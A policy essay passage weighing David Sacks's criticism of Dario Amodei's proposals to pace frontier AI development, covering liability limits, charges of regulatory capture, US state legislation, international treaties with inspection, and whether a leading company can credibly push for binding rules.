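David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, says that companies worried about their own speed should slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarizes his argument by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need Washington's permission. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline the industry, rather than official approval of models. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning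 that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors.

Sacks is right that a company may slow down alone, and Anthropic's fortnight suggests how far a company will go when nobody requires it to. Amodei replies that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, however safe the others are. Liability gives companies good reason to prevent ordinary harms, but it doesn't solve this problem because a company can't lose more than everything it owns. A company worth $2 trillion has no more to lose from a $20 trillion catastrophe than from a $2 trillion one, and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction.

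The charge of capture is harder to dismiss. Rules that apply only near the frontier don't burden a small start-up, so they aren't the classic kind that protects large companies from newcomers. The waiting period would also be hardest on whichever company has the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. But a general limit on speed tends to preserve the existing order, and Amodei pairs his rules with export controls and a crackdown on distillation that would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf, who wants much tougher regulation than Sacks does, similarly complains that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. A proposal that serves the company can still be right, but the company's interest in it is a reason for somebody else to write the details.

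It is uncertain whether lawmakers will hold developers to their purpose. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they enacted. In Massachusetts, the state senate has passed a requirement for independent tests of the most capable models. The lower house's version has no such provision, and the bill will die if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). More than a year after California passed its frontier AI law, much still depends on how the state implements it (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A later legislature can also repeal a law, and a hostile administration can decline to enforce it.

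### Treaties

Domestic law doesn't bind developers in other countries, so governments need treaties to do that. The AI Futures Project has published an ambitious plan for an international slowdown, but its *How to pace the US frontier* also proposes rules that the United States could adopt alone. So far, the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

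Any country can leave a treaty. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, which is about the length of the American lead in AI. A country can also stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a vast secret programme after signing the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspection. An AI treaty would need one, and evaluators who had already learned to check a company's training runs would know much of what inspectors need to know. So the modest first step of Amodei's plan might matter most as preparation for the last, provided that each government lets the other's inspectors in.

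### Does it help to be winning?

Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy, the race to the top. The leading company can pull others along with more force, but being ahead also speeds up the field. He gives hiring as an example of this pull. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

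That is a good way to spread things a rival can adopt with little sacrifice. For binding rules, a strong competitor helps mainly because it has something to give up and knows things outsiders don't. A campaign group couldn't have published OpenAI's loss figures or responded with Anthropic's own. Rivals also have a reason to listen when a company near the front offers to slow down, because they would gain from its restraint.

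The harder a company competes, the more reason legislators have to be suspicious, because its warnings sound more like advertising and its proposed rules more like an attempt to protect its lead. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience, but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the stock market listing.

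Competing hard probably helps a company win agreements from its rivals but makes it less able to get laws passed. For that it needs allies with less to gain, and some of the best have worked inside the industry. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' July letter about pacing. Coxon's public warning came four days before Amodei's first essay on pacing.

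Anthropic could also make itself more credible. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could commit to the waiting period, set it at the 60 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and give its evaluators the right to announce any breach. It would lose some of its lead, but legislators would have better evidence that it wants the rule for more than its effect on competitors.
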